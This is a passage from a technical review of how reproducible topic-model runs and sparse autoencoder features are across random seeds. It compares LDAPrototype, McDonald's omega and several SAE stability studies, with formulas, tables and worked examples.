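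The next step compares whole runs with a score called S-CLOP. The method pools the topics of the runs it is comparing and builds a tree by repeatedly merging the most similar groups of topics. It then has to decide where to cut each branch. Ideally, every group would contain exactly one topic from each run. If $t_r$ is the number of topics that run $r$ contributes to a group $g$, and there are $R$ runs, the group's departure from this ideal is

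$$U(g) = \left( \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} |t_r - 1| \right) \left( \sum_{r=1}^{R} t_r \right)$$

The method cuts the tree where the sum of these values is smallest. With $K$ topics per run, the score is

$$\text{S-CLOP} = 1 - \frac{1}{K(R-1)} \sum_{g} U(g)$$

LDAPrototype always compares two runs at a time, which makes the score easy to interpret. A pair with one topic from each run has $U = 0$, and a topic on its own has $U = 1/2$. If each run has 50 topics and 16 of the 100 topics have no partner, S-CLOP is $1 - 8/50 = 0.84$, which is the share of topics with a partner. The similarities determine which topics merge first, but once two topics form a pair, their similarity doesn't affect the score.

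Finally, the method averages each run's S-CLOP with all the others and keeps the run with the highest average, called the prototype.

S-CLOP can also compare more than two runs. Rieger and colleagues applied it to three prototype runs from different batches and one especially untypical run, all on the *USA Today* articles. The 200 topics formed 61 groups with a total $U$ of 25, so the score was $1 - 25/150 = 0.83$. All four runs had topics on the Trump–Clinton campaign and Olympic medals, but the untypical run also had topics on video games and terrorism that had no close counterparts in the others.

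### Is the most typical run the most accurate?

*LDAPrototype* (Rieger, Jentsch and Rahnenführer, 2024) tested whether prototypes are more reproducible than ordinary runs. The researchers made 100 batches of 100 runs on the *USA Today* articles, chose the prototype from each batch, and calculated the average S-CLOP between the prototypes. They also tried choosing runs by perplexity and by normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the words in a text, so lower is better. NPMI measures a topic's coherence by how often its top words occur together, in this case in Wikipedia.

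| Rule for choosing a run | Choosing from 10 runs | Choosing from 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None (average run) | 0.8429 | 0.8425 |
| Highest NPMI | 0.8485 | 0.8493 |
| Lowest perplexity | 0.8578 | 0.8674 |
| LDAPrototype | 0.8622 | 0.8858 |

With 100 runs to choose from, LDAPrototype raised average agreement from 0.8425 to 0.8858. About two more topics out of 50 had a partner, which closed about 27% of the gap to perfect agreement. The method also improved agreement on the other collections tested this way, but finding one prototype for nearly two million *New York Times* articles took about 130 days on a single processor core.

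These results do not show that the prototype is more accurate, and the paper leaves topic quality to later studies with human judges. The perplexity result gives some indirect support for its accuracy. The runs that fitted the text best resembled one another more than average runs did, so typical runs and well-fitting runs may overlap. But the paper cites earlier research in which measures like perplexity correlated negatively with people's judgements of topic quality.

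Which run is most typical also depends on the similarity measure. The paper compares prototypes chosen with four measures, and under each measure, the prototypes chosen with it scored highest. It calls the search for the best measure a "vicious circle", since it would require already knowing which measure to judge by.

The rule can favour a poor solution that most runs share, as can the search for a consistent ICA run. In the blog example, a prototype would show one version of the economy topics and hide the other. Still, unlike choosing by hand, a fixed rule prevents analysts from picking the run that best supports their hypothesis.

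### Fifty corpora with known topics

Measuring accuracy directly requires documents whose true topics are known. Magsarjav and colleagues created such documents using the random process that LDA assumes. They defined ten topics over a vocabulary of 1,000 words and generated 50 corpora from them, each with 1,000 documents of 100 to 300 words. They then fitted LDA to every corpus 50 times, using a different seed each time.

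They repeated the experiment with five kinds of topic:

- **Uniform separable:** each topic has 100 words of its own, all equally likely.
- **Normal, in two versions:** each topic has its own stretch of the vocabulary, and the probabilities follow a bell curve around the middle of it, with a standard deviation of 1 or 10 word positions.
- **Dirichlet, in two versions:** the probabilities are random and concentrated on very few words. Two words drawn from the same topic are identical about half the time when the Dirichlet parameter is 0.001, and about 91% of the time when it is 0.0001.

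For each corpus $i$, Magsarjav and colleagues matched the topics of the first fit with those of the other 49 and averaged the similarities within each pair of fits. This gave 49 scores, with mean $\bar{m}_i$ and variance $\text{var}(m_i)$. Perfect agreement would mean a mean of 1 and a variance of 0, and they defined instability as the average distance from that point over the $t = 50$ corpora:

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \sqrt{(\bar{m}_i - 1)^2 + \text{var}(m_i)^2}$$

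Instability under this formula is close to 1 minus the average similarity, and the spread of the scores has little effect. If every score is 0.8, instability is 0.200. If half the scores are 1 and half are 0.6, it is 0.204.

They then calculated the same quantity using the similarity between each fit and the true topics. The table shows whether the fits were more similar to one another (agreement) or to the true topics (recovery) when LDA had the correct number of topics.

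| True topics | Jensen–Shannon | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform separable | Agreement, by far | Recovery, slightly | Recovery |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Agreement, by far | Agreement, slightly | About equal |
| Normal, standard deviation 10 | Agreement, by far | Agreement | Agreement |
| Dirichlet, both versions | Agreement, by far | Agreement | Agreement |

In most cases, the fits resembled one another more than they resembled the truth, which means that they share errors. Suppose each fit gets nine of a topic's ten top words right, and each makes a different mistake. Each fit then has a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82, with the truth, but two fits share only eight words, so their index with each other is 8/12, or 0.67. Independent errors therefore make agreement lower than recovery. If every fit makes the same mistake, agreement is 1 while recovery stays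 at 0.82.

All 50 fits of a corpus use the same documents, so some of their shared error is sampling error rather than a result of LDA settling on the wrong topics. In the uniform case, a corpus has about 20,000 words per topic. Even if LDA assigned every word to the right topic, chance variation in the word counts would limit the Jensen–Shannon similarity to the true topics to about 0.97, while the fits would agree perfectly with each other.

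Magsarjav and colleagues introduced another shared error when they generated the corpora. Words with very low probabilities often did not appear, so the researchers inserted each missing word about three times on average. This mattered most for the Dirichlet topics with the smaller parameter, where 20,000 random draws from a topic would produce only about two different words. Most of the words in such a topic's true top ten are too rare to occur naturally, so no method could identify them from the text, and the low recovery of those lists is weak evidence about LDA.

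The uniform topics are the main exception in the table, and their scores are puzzling. Both agreement and recovery were nearly perfect under the Jaccard index, yet a topic with 100 equally likely words has no true top ten. If each top ten were chosen at random from those 100 words, the fitted and true lists would share only one word on average. This result is therefore weak evidence that LDA recovers well-separated topics.

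The experiment supports the warning that agreement can exceed recovery, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from LDA repeatedly finding the wrong topics. Comparing fits to different corpora would help, because the corpora would share the true topics but not the sampling error.

### Instability and the number of topics

Magsarjav and colleagues also fitted models with 5 to 20 topics. Although the topics were often inaccurate, instability usually changed near the correct number, ten. Measured with Jensen–Shannon similarity, instability dipped at ten for every kind of topic except the normal ones with a standard deviation of 10. Measured with the Jaccard index, it generally fell until ten and then levelled off, so the index was better at ruling out too few topics than too many. NPMI peaked at ten only for the uniform topics and generally peaked at smaller numbers for the others.

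They repeated the analysis on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of more than 18,000 messages from 20 internet discussion groups, using 13 to 28 topics. Instability was lowest near 20 topics when measured with the Jaccard index or rank-biased overlap, but lowest at 13, the smallest number they tried, when measured with Jensen–Shannon similarity. The 20 groups are only a rough guide to the correct number of topics, since one group can cover several topics and one topic can appear in several groups.

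Other collections show no such signal. In the LDAPrototype study, the average similarity between runs on 91 Reuters articles fell from 0.90 with five topics to 0.75 with ten and 0.65 with fifteen. As in ICA, selecting for stability would favour the smallest model.

### A reliability coefficient from psychology

Another common score is the share of topics that match across runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Reliability of Topic Modeling*, object that the cut-off is arbitrary and that the score ignores how the model assigns topics to documents. They propose McDonald's omega, which psychologists use to check whether the questions in a test measure the same trait. Each run plays the part of a question, and the true topic plays the part of the trait. For one topic and $n$ runs,

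$$\omega = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\right)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \theta_{ii}}$$

where $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly run $i$ reflects what the runs have in common and $\theta_{ii}$ is the variance of its error. The "true topic" here is only this common factor, so an error that all runs share counts as part of it.

Omega in this form measures the reliability of the runs taken together, not of a single run. If every run has $\lambda = 0.6$ and an error variance of 0.64, any two runs correlate at only 0.36. Omega is then 0.53 for two runs, 0.85 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. An analyst who plans to report one run could easily mistake 0.98 for the reliability of that run.

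Schroeder and Wood-Doughty first tested omega on 10,000 artificial texts with two topics. Nine of ten LDA runs were nearly identical and assigned each document almost entirely to one topic. The remaining run split every document about equally between the two, although the correct topic almost always had the slightly larger share. The usual score was a perfect 1. Omega was 0.997 across all ten runs and 0.913 for the odd run paired with a normal one. Omega stayed high because it allows runs to differ in scale. Cronbach's alpha, an older coefficient that does not allow this, fell to 0.42 for the same pair.

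They then generated 10,000 texts from a model with 200 topics and fitted LDA with too few topics, running each setting 100 times. Omega was about 0.69 with 20 or 50 topics and 0.57 with 100. The same runs could look almost perfectly reliable or completely unreliable depending on the coefficient. With 100 topics, the usual score was 0.022, a multi-topic version of alpha was −48.55, and maximal reliability was 0.9999997. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty attribute the negative values to violated assumptions and recommend omega because it responded most sensibly when they removed words from the texts.

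Their last test used 5,223 complaints about cryptocurrency companies. They fitted LDA 100 times for each number of topics and used the topics to predict whether a company had responded on time. The table also shows the weight of the word "case" in the prediction, calculated from the weights of the topics containing it.

| Topics | Omega | Median prediction accuracy | Range of weights for "case" |
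|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.75 | −1 to 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | −9.8 to 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.84 | −19.9 to 42.6 |

Using more topics made the predictions more accurate but the topics less reliable. This is not a problem for someone who only needs the predictions, but a consumer group that used the weights to advise people on writing complaints might recommend mentioning a case number based on one run and advise against it based on another.

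## How many sparse autoencoder features recur across seeds

Published estimates of the share of SAE features that recur when only the seed changes range from 30% to more than 90%. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers trained the SAEs and what they counted as a match. The table compares the main experiments of three studies. An MLP is a feedforward block inside a model layer, and the residual stream is the running sum that each layer reads and adds to.

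| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-160M | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
| Activations | Output of the sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 8 | Residual stream, layer 7 |
| Features per SAE | 32,768 | 16,384 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million | 1 billion |
| Runs | 9 | 3 | 96 |
| Vectors compared | Encoder and decoder | Decoder | Decoder |
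| Main result for TopK SAEs | Two runs share 42% of features | Mean similarity of 0.82 | Mean recurrence rate of about 0.75 |

Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so the runs within each study differed only in their initial weights. Song and colleagues also describe their runs as differing only in the initialization seed.

Comparisons of other groups' released SAEs need a similar check. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. Similar features in two of those SAEs may therefore come partly from the shared seed.

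### Two runs and nine runs

Using their strict test on both encoder and decoder vectors, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features.

They then trained seven more SAEs. Averaged over the nine runs, about 35% of a run's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each other run, only about 1% would have had no match, because $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. Features therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

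The share of unmatched features fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls towards zero. This suggests that some features would stay unmatched no matter how many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

The lowest figure, 30%, comes from two TopK SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Both the model and the dictionary are larger than in the Pythia experiment, so the comparison does not show which of them lowered the share. The Llama SAEs shared more features than the Pythia SAEs, about 39,000 compared with 14,000.

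The revised version of the paper, which appeared at a 2026 conference, gives the same three percentages. However, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reports 53% instead of 42% for what looks like the same experiment, with the same model, MLP, number of features, amount of training data and matching rule. In the blog post, adding a third seed lowered the share of unmatched features from 47% to 35%, a level the paper reached only with nine seeds. Neither the paper nor the post explains the difference, so the 42% should be treated as uncertain by at least ten percentage points.

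### Average similarity in real and simulated data

Song and colleagues reported PW-MCC, the mean cosine between matched decoder vectors. They trained SAEs of several architectures at six levels of sparsity and, for each architecture, kept the level with the highest PW-MCC. The best TopK SAE on Pythia-160M had 20 active features and scored 0.82. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, the best TopK SAE had 65,536 features, 80 of them active, and scored 0.79 across two seeds. Because Song and colleagues selected these settings for consistency, an SAE tuned for reconstruction may well score lower.

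In simulations, Song and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with standard SAEs, which use a ReLU function and an L1 penalty. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the penalty discourages large feature strengths. They drew a true dictionary of 16 random directions in 8 dimensions and made 50,000 data points, each a sum of 3 of those directions with random weights. They then trained SAEs with 16 features and set the TopK SAEs to use 3 per data point. The mean similarity to the true dictionary was 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard SAEs. Agreement between five seeds converged to similar values.

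The standard SAE's score of 0.63 is barely above chance, so it recovered almost nothing. In only 8 dimensions, random directions are often fairly close to each other, so the best one-to-one matching between two unrelated dictionaries of 16 directions already has a mean similarity of about 0.6.

The simulation may have put the standard SAE at a disadvantage, though. Half of the random weights were negative, and a ReLU feature cannot have a negative strength, so a standard SAE would need two opposite features to represent each true direction. The TopK encoder in Song and colleagues' proofs keeps the sign of each strength. If the simulated TopK SAEs did the same, they needed only one feature per direction.

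Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement between TopK SAEs. It rests on the spark condition, which requires that no two different combinations of at most $k$ features produce the same activation vector. If two dictionaries of $d$ features both satisfy this condition and both reproduce the data perfectly with $k$ features at a time, they must be the same up to order and scale, provided the data are varied enough. The theorem guarantees this for a suitable set of

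$$n = k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples. For the simulation, $n$ is 940,800, about 19 times the number of data points Song and colleagues used. For an SAE with 16,384 features and 20 active ones, it is about $10^{133}$. The number is sufficient and not necessary, since the simulated TopK SAEs agreed with far less data. But SAEs on language models also leave a reconstruction error, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

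A dictionary twice as large as the true one lowered agreement between seeds much more than it lowered recovery of the true features, while one that was too small lowered both. With 80 learned features for 800 true ones, agreement (PW-MCC) was 0.60 and recovery was 0.75. That recovery score makes the learned features look more accurate than they are, because each one can be matched with any of the 800 true features.

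### Recurrence over 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs so that they could estimate a recurrence rate for each feature. They picked one run as an anchor and looked in each of the other 95 for a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. If feature $i$ has a match in $X_i$ of them, its recurrence rate is

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

A feature counts as stable if its rate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more runs) and unstable if its rate is at most 0.05 (a match in 4 or fewer). In the main experiment, 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The remaining 38% must have averaged about 0.6, since the overall mean rate was 0.75.

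The paper also gives a second pair of figures for the same model, layer and dictionary size, 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable, so differences of a few percentage points between its settings may mean little.

### Why the three figures differ

The mean recurrence rate of 0.75 from Gerasimov and colleagues and the 42% from Paulo and Belrose are both the share of one run's features that have a match in another run. PW-MCC is an average similarity and cannot be converted into such a share. But 17% of the matched TopK pairs that Song and colleagues list had a cosine below 0.58, so at most 83% can have passed a cut-off of 0.7. Their result may therefore be close to that of Gerasimov and colleagues, with the figure from Paulo and Belrose as the outlier.

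Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, which allows a closer comparison. At layer 7, 56.9% of the features were stable and 9.6% were unstable. Even if every feature had the lowest rate its category allows, the mean recurrence rate would be about 0.56, well above 0.42. Differences in base model and dictionary size therefore cannot explain the whole gap.

The matching rule is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, since both found that one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same result. The amount of training is unlikely to explain it either, because longer training raises agreement, and Paulo and Belrose trained for longer but found less agreement.

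The encoder requirement is a more likely cause. When Jedryszek and Crook applied both tests to the same SAEs, far fewer features passed the test that includes the encoder. The effect was probably smaller for Paulo and Belrose because their encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated, but a feature can still fail with an encoder cosine just below 0.7. Counting matches between the same SAEs by decoder alone would show how much the requirement matters.

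The studies also used different activations, with Paulo and Belrose using MLP outputs and Gerasimov and colleagues using the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for MLP outputs than for the residual stream on GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not on Pythia. Results also varied by layer. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues classified 21.9% of features as unstable at layer 4, 8.0% at layer 7 and 3.1% at layer 10. On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last layer.

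### TopK and ReLU SAEs

The studies' results seem to conflict on which architecture is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that standard ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 shared more features between seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. They also cite two earlier studies of ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries, in which more than 90% of features recurred on GPT-2. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with TopK SAEs the most consistent of seven architectures on both models.

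Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure comes from TopK SAEs, so it is not evidence that standard SAEs are less consistent. Song and colleagues cite it as a result for standard SAEs, which would support their own ranking.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) architectures with the same number of features on GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, below which the feature is inactive.

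| Architecture | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about the same number of active features (62 and 64), the ReLU SAE is much more stable than the TopK SAE but reconstructs the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The ReLU SAE is still more stable when the two have nearly the same explained variance, so worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain its stability. However, it needs almost three times as many active features to match the TopK SAE's explained variance (91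 compared with 32). JumpReLU with 93 active features matches the reconstruction of TopK with 80 and has a third as many unstable features.

The next table gives the PW-MCC scores that Song and colleagues found for five of their architectures. BatchTopK limits the average number of active features per token across a batch instead of the number for each token. Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

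| Architecture | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (ReLU with L1 penalty) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Dead features explain at least part of the standard SAE's low score. On Pythia, many of its features were almost never active, and the distribution of matched similarities had a peak at zero. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so dead features count as much as any others. If 40% of features are dead and match at 0.1 while the rest match at 0.8, the mean is 0.52. JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia also had many dead features.

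The ReLU SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained cannot have had this problem to the same degree. A dead feature that stays near its random starting direction has no match in other runs and so counts as unstable, but only 0.3% of the features were unstable. Their training also included a term that revives inactive features.

The choice of settings may also have mattered. On Pythia, the standard SAE scored highest with the strongest of the six penalties that Song and colleagues tried, so it might have scored higher with a stronger one. This doesn't apply to Gemma, where a medium penalty was best and the standard SAE still came last.

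The results are therefore compatible. ReLU SAEs can be more stable than TopK SAEs if few of their features are dead, as on GPT-2, but a standard SAE with a large share of dead features scores poorly on a measure that includes them. Comparing live features at equal sparsity on Pythia or Gemma would show whether the GPT-2 ranking holds there.

It is less clear why TopK SAEs should be less stable. In the revised version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose suggest that the TopK function's discontinuity may be the cause. A tiny change in the input can replace one feature in the top $k$ with another, which may make an objective with many local optima even harder to optimize. They did not test this explanation.

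### Dictionary width

Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs on Pythia-160M shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. EleutherAI's blog post reports the same trend under a looser rule, which ignores cosine similarity and counts a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings pair it with the same partner. With 131,000 features, more than 30% failed this test.

Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent trend. The table gives the share of stable features, with the unstable share in brackets, for five of the nine layers they tested.

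| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% (21.9%) | 35.6% (16.1%) | 38.7% (8.8%) |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% (8.0%) | 44.0% (6.6%) | 43.2% (5.1%) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% (13.6%) | 55.8% (10.9%) | 63.4% (4.9%) |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% (6.2%) | 56.9% (9.6%) | 31.6% (46.8%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 68.1% (0.5%) | 62.9% (0.8%) | 50.9% (2.0%) |

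Wider dictionaries were more stable at layer 4 of both small models and less stable at layer 18 of Gemma. At layer 7 of Pythia, nearly half the features became unstable at the largest width. Such a sharp jump at one layer may come from a training problem at that setting and is weak evidence about width in general.

Part of the disagreement may come from the matching rules. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature more candidates in a wider dictionary, while one-to-one matching with an encoder test is stricter. Training length may also contribute. If the number of active features per token stays the same, each feature in a dictionary four times as large is active on a quarter as many tokens on average. A wide SAE can then look less reproducible because its features have had less training.

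When wider SAEs share a smaller fraction of their features across seeds, they may still learn the features that narrow ones find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a model has a fixed set of true features and that an SAE of suitable sparsity learns the most common ones first. A wider SAE would then learn the same common features and add rarer ones. The theory guarantees recovery only for features that are common enough, so the rarest features in a wide SAE could still differ between seeds.

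They tested this by comparing SAEs of different widths trained on text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. In SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one embedding model and 69.4% for another had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. When they trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, any two shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components shared at most 15%, so similarity between the collections does not by itself explain the overlap.

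These comparisons change more than the seed, so they are harder tests than a restart. They show that a large group of features can persist when the width or data changes, even if a wide dictionary also contains many that do not recur.

### Sparsity and training length

In most of these experiments, runs agreed less when more features were allowed to be active at once (a larger $k$). Paulo and Belrose found this on Pythia, as did Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2, where the unstable share of features in TopK SAEs rose from 5.3% at $k = 32$ to 11.8% at $k = 80$. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so an analyst who chooses $k$ by reconstruction alone will tend to choose a less reproducible SAE.

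*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that far fewer features were stable across seeds when $k$, the number of active features, was large. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$ and about 56% at $k = 128$, but almost none at $k = 256$.

Using too few active features can also cause problems. In another simulation by Song and colleagues, 8 of 40 true features were active in each data point. Recovery was best when the SAE also used 8, and it fell quickly with fewer and slowly with more. The simulation is a poor model of an SAE on a language model, because its data had only 8 dimensions. Any 8 independent directions can reproduce any point in that space, so the spark condition fails. The result on Gemma is more direct evidence of an optimum. A TopK SAE with 80 active features was more consistent than those with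 20 or 40, or with 160 or more.

Longer training generally makes runs agree more. Gerasimov and colleagues varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens in their main setting. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off at about 8%, or roughly 1,300 of the 16,384 features. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, though more and more slowly. More training therefore makes some of the features that recur in only part of the runs stable, but most of those that almost never recur stay unstable.

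The plateau applies to one TopK setting on one layer of GPT-2. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, the share of stable features in SAEs with 64 and 128 active features rose slowly at first as training continued, then faster, and then flattened. An analyst who stops training early could mistake an undertrained SAE for an unstable one. With 256 active features, however, the share stayed near zero at every training length up to a billion tokens.

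Training length also complicates comparisons between architectures. Song and colleagues trained for 500 million tokens, and their BatchTopK SAEs were still becoming more consistent at the end. BatchTopK started below Gated SAEs and later overtook them, so stopping earlier would have changed the ranking. In the GPT-2 experiments, where training lasted twice as long, BatchTopK and TopK were almost equally consistent.

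### Feature frequency

Common features tend to recur more reliably than rare ones. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from two TopK runs on Pythia by how often the less active feature in each pair fired.

| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
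| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Their simulations suggest a reason. They divided 800 true features into ten groups, made some groups much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 features. The number of learned features devoted to a group was roughly proportional to its frequency to the power 1.4, so a group twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. Rare groups received too few learned features to represent all their true features, so different runs could learn different parts of the same group.

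Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency on GPT-2, where stable features were active on an average of 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The rarest features usually had no counterpart in any other run and the most frequent ones had counterparts in all eight, but many unmatched features were active more often than the average feature that recurred in every run.

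Frequency is a poor guide to whether a particular feature will recur. In the table, the mean cosine rises by only 0.15 between the second group and the fourth, while the cosines within each group have a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* measured how well statistics from a single run predict stability, using the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Frequency alone reached 0.610, while six statistics together reached 0.869. Much of what determines whether a feature recurs can therefore be measured in a single run, but frequency captures only a small part of it.

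## Why some sparse autoencoder features do not recur

How often a feature is active predicts only a small part of whether it recurs across seeds. Researchers have proposed other causes: the data may not determine the feature, training may have missed it, or different runs may divide a larger structure differently. Only some of these causes would mean that SAEs are the wrong method for a model's activations.

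### The spark condition

The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues apply to TopK SAEs rests on the spark condition. In symbols, let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the features, and let $f$ be a code, a list of strengths of which at most $k$ are non-zero. Different codes must produce different activation vectors:

$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f'$$

This condition is equivalent to requiring every set of $2k$ features to be linearly independent, so that no feature in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose three features point at 0°, 60° and 120° in one plane. The vector at 60° is the sum of the other two, so an activation in that direction could come from one active feature or from two, and the condition fails for $k = 2$. A dictionary can satisfy the condition even if it has more features than dimensions. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so every set of 128 features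 can be independent, as $k = 64$ requires.

The theorem has four premises, and trained TopK SAEs clearly meet only one of them.

| Premise | Do trained TopK SAEs meet it? |
|---|---|
| At most $k$ features are active | Yes, by design |
| Reconstruction is exact | No. With 64 active features on GPT-2, about 11% of the variance remains unexplained |
| Both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition | Unknown, because there are far too many sets of features to check |
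| The data contain enough combinations of features | Unknown, because nobody knows the true features |

Song and colleagues argue that training encourages the spark condition. If the encoder $E$ recovers every code $f$ from the vector $Af$, then $Af = Af'$ implies $f = E(Af) = E(Af') = f'$. But training only rewards an SAE for reproducing the language model's activations, and it never tests the encoder on arbitrary codes. Nelson and colleagues also cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite features. Exactly opposite features are linearly dependent, so these pairs come close to breaking the condition.

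When a premise fails, the theorem no longer guarantees that runs will agree, but they still may. An earlier version of the theorem, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), requires the spark condition only of the dictionary that generated the data. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, proved that noisy data can determine some or all of the original features even if that dictionary fails the condition or the analyst overestimates the dictionary's size. A data set may therefore determine some features but not others, much as ICA can recover the non-Gaussian sources in a mixture but not the Gaussian ones.

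### Identical dictionaries with different codes

Two SAEs can also have identical dictionaries and disagree about which features are active. Take four features in one plane:

$$D_1 = (1, 0), \quad D_2 = (0, 1), \quad D_3 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2, 1), \quad D_4 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1, 2)$$

The activation $(3, 3)$ equals $3D_1 + 3D_2$ and also $\sqrt5\,D_3 + \sqrt5\,D_4$. Both codes are exact and use two features, so a TopK SAE could learn either. An L1 penalty would favor the second, because its strengths add up to 4.47 rather than 6. This may be one reason why ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

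In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues use a dictionary of this kind to prove that for any continuous encoder, another encoder reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Dictionaries can therefore agree while codes differ, and an analyst who wants to know which features are active on a given sentence needs both the dictionaries and the codes to agree.

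Their experiments suggest that ambiguity in the codes matters in practice. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, 40 of them active at a time, on Pythia-160M. The mean cosine between matched decoder vectors was 0.813, but the average Jaccard index between the sets of features active on the same input was only 0.398, or about 23 shared features out of 40. Some of the difference between these sets must come from features with no counterpart in the other dictionary, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the ambiguity.

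Nelson and colleagues then looked for a condition that would fix both the dictionary and the codes. They started from the restricted isometry property, which requires

$$(1-\delta)\,\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\,\|z\|^2$$

for every sparse code $z$ and some small $\delta$. In plain terms, the features in any small set must be nearly perpendicular, so that the length of the vector they produce is close to the length of the code. Two features with a cosine of 0.95 violate this badly. Giving them strengths of 1 and −1 produces a code with a squared length of 2, but the two nearly cancel, and the resulting vector has a squared length of only 0.1.

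The lower bound limits how much two codes for the same activation can differ. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ use the same dictionary and both reconstruct the activation to within a distance $e$. Then $Dz$ and $Dz'$ are at most $2e$ apart, and applying the bound to $z - z'$ gives

$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2e}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}$$

With no reconstruction error, the codes must be equal. The property is a stricter form of the spark condition because it also limits how much the codes can differ when the error is small.

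Checking every small set in a dictionary of thousands of features is impossible, so Nelson and colleagues propose an approximate version that requires the inequality to hold only for sets that combine the features active on one input with those active on another. They prove that two SAEs that satisfy this condition have nearly the same dictionary and codes if their reconstruction errors are small and the data are varied enough. When they later formalized the proof in Lean, a program that checks proofs, they found that their original assumption about the data's variety was too weak and replaced it.

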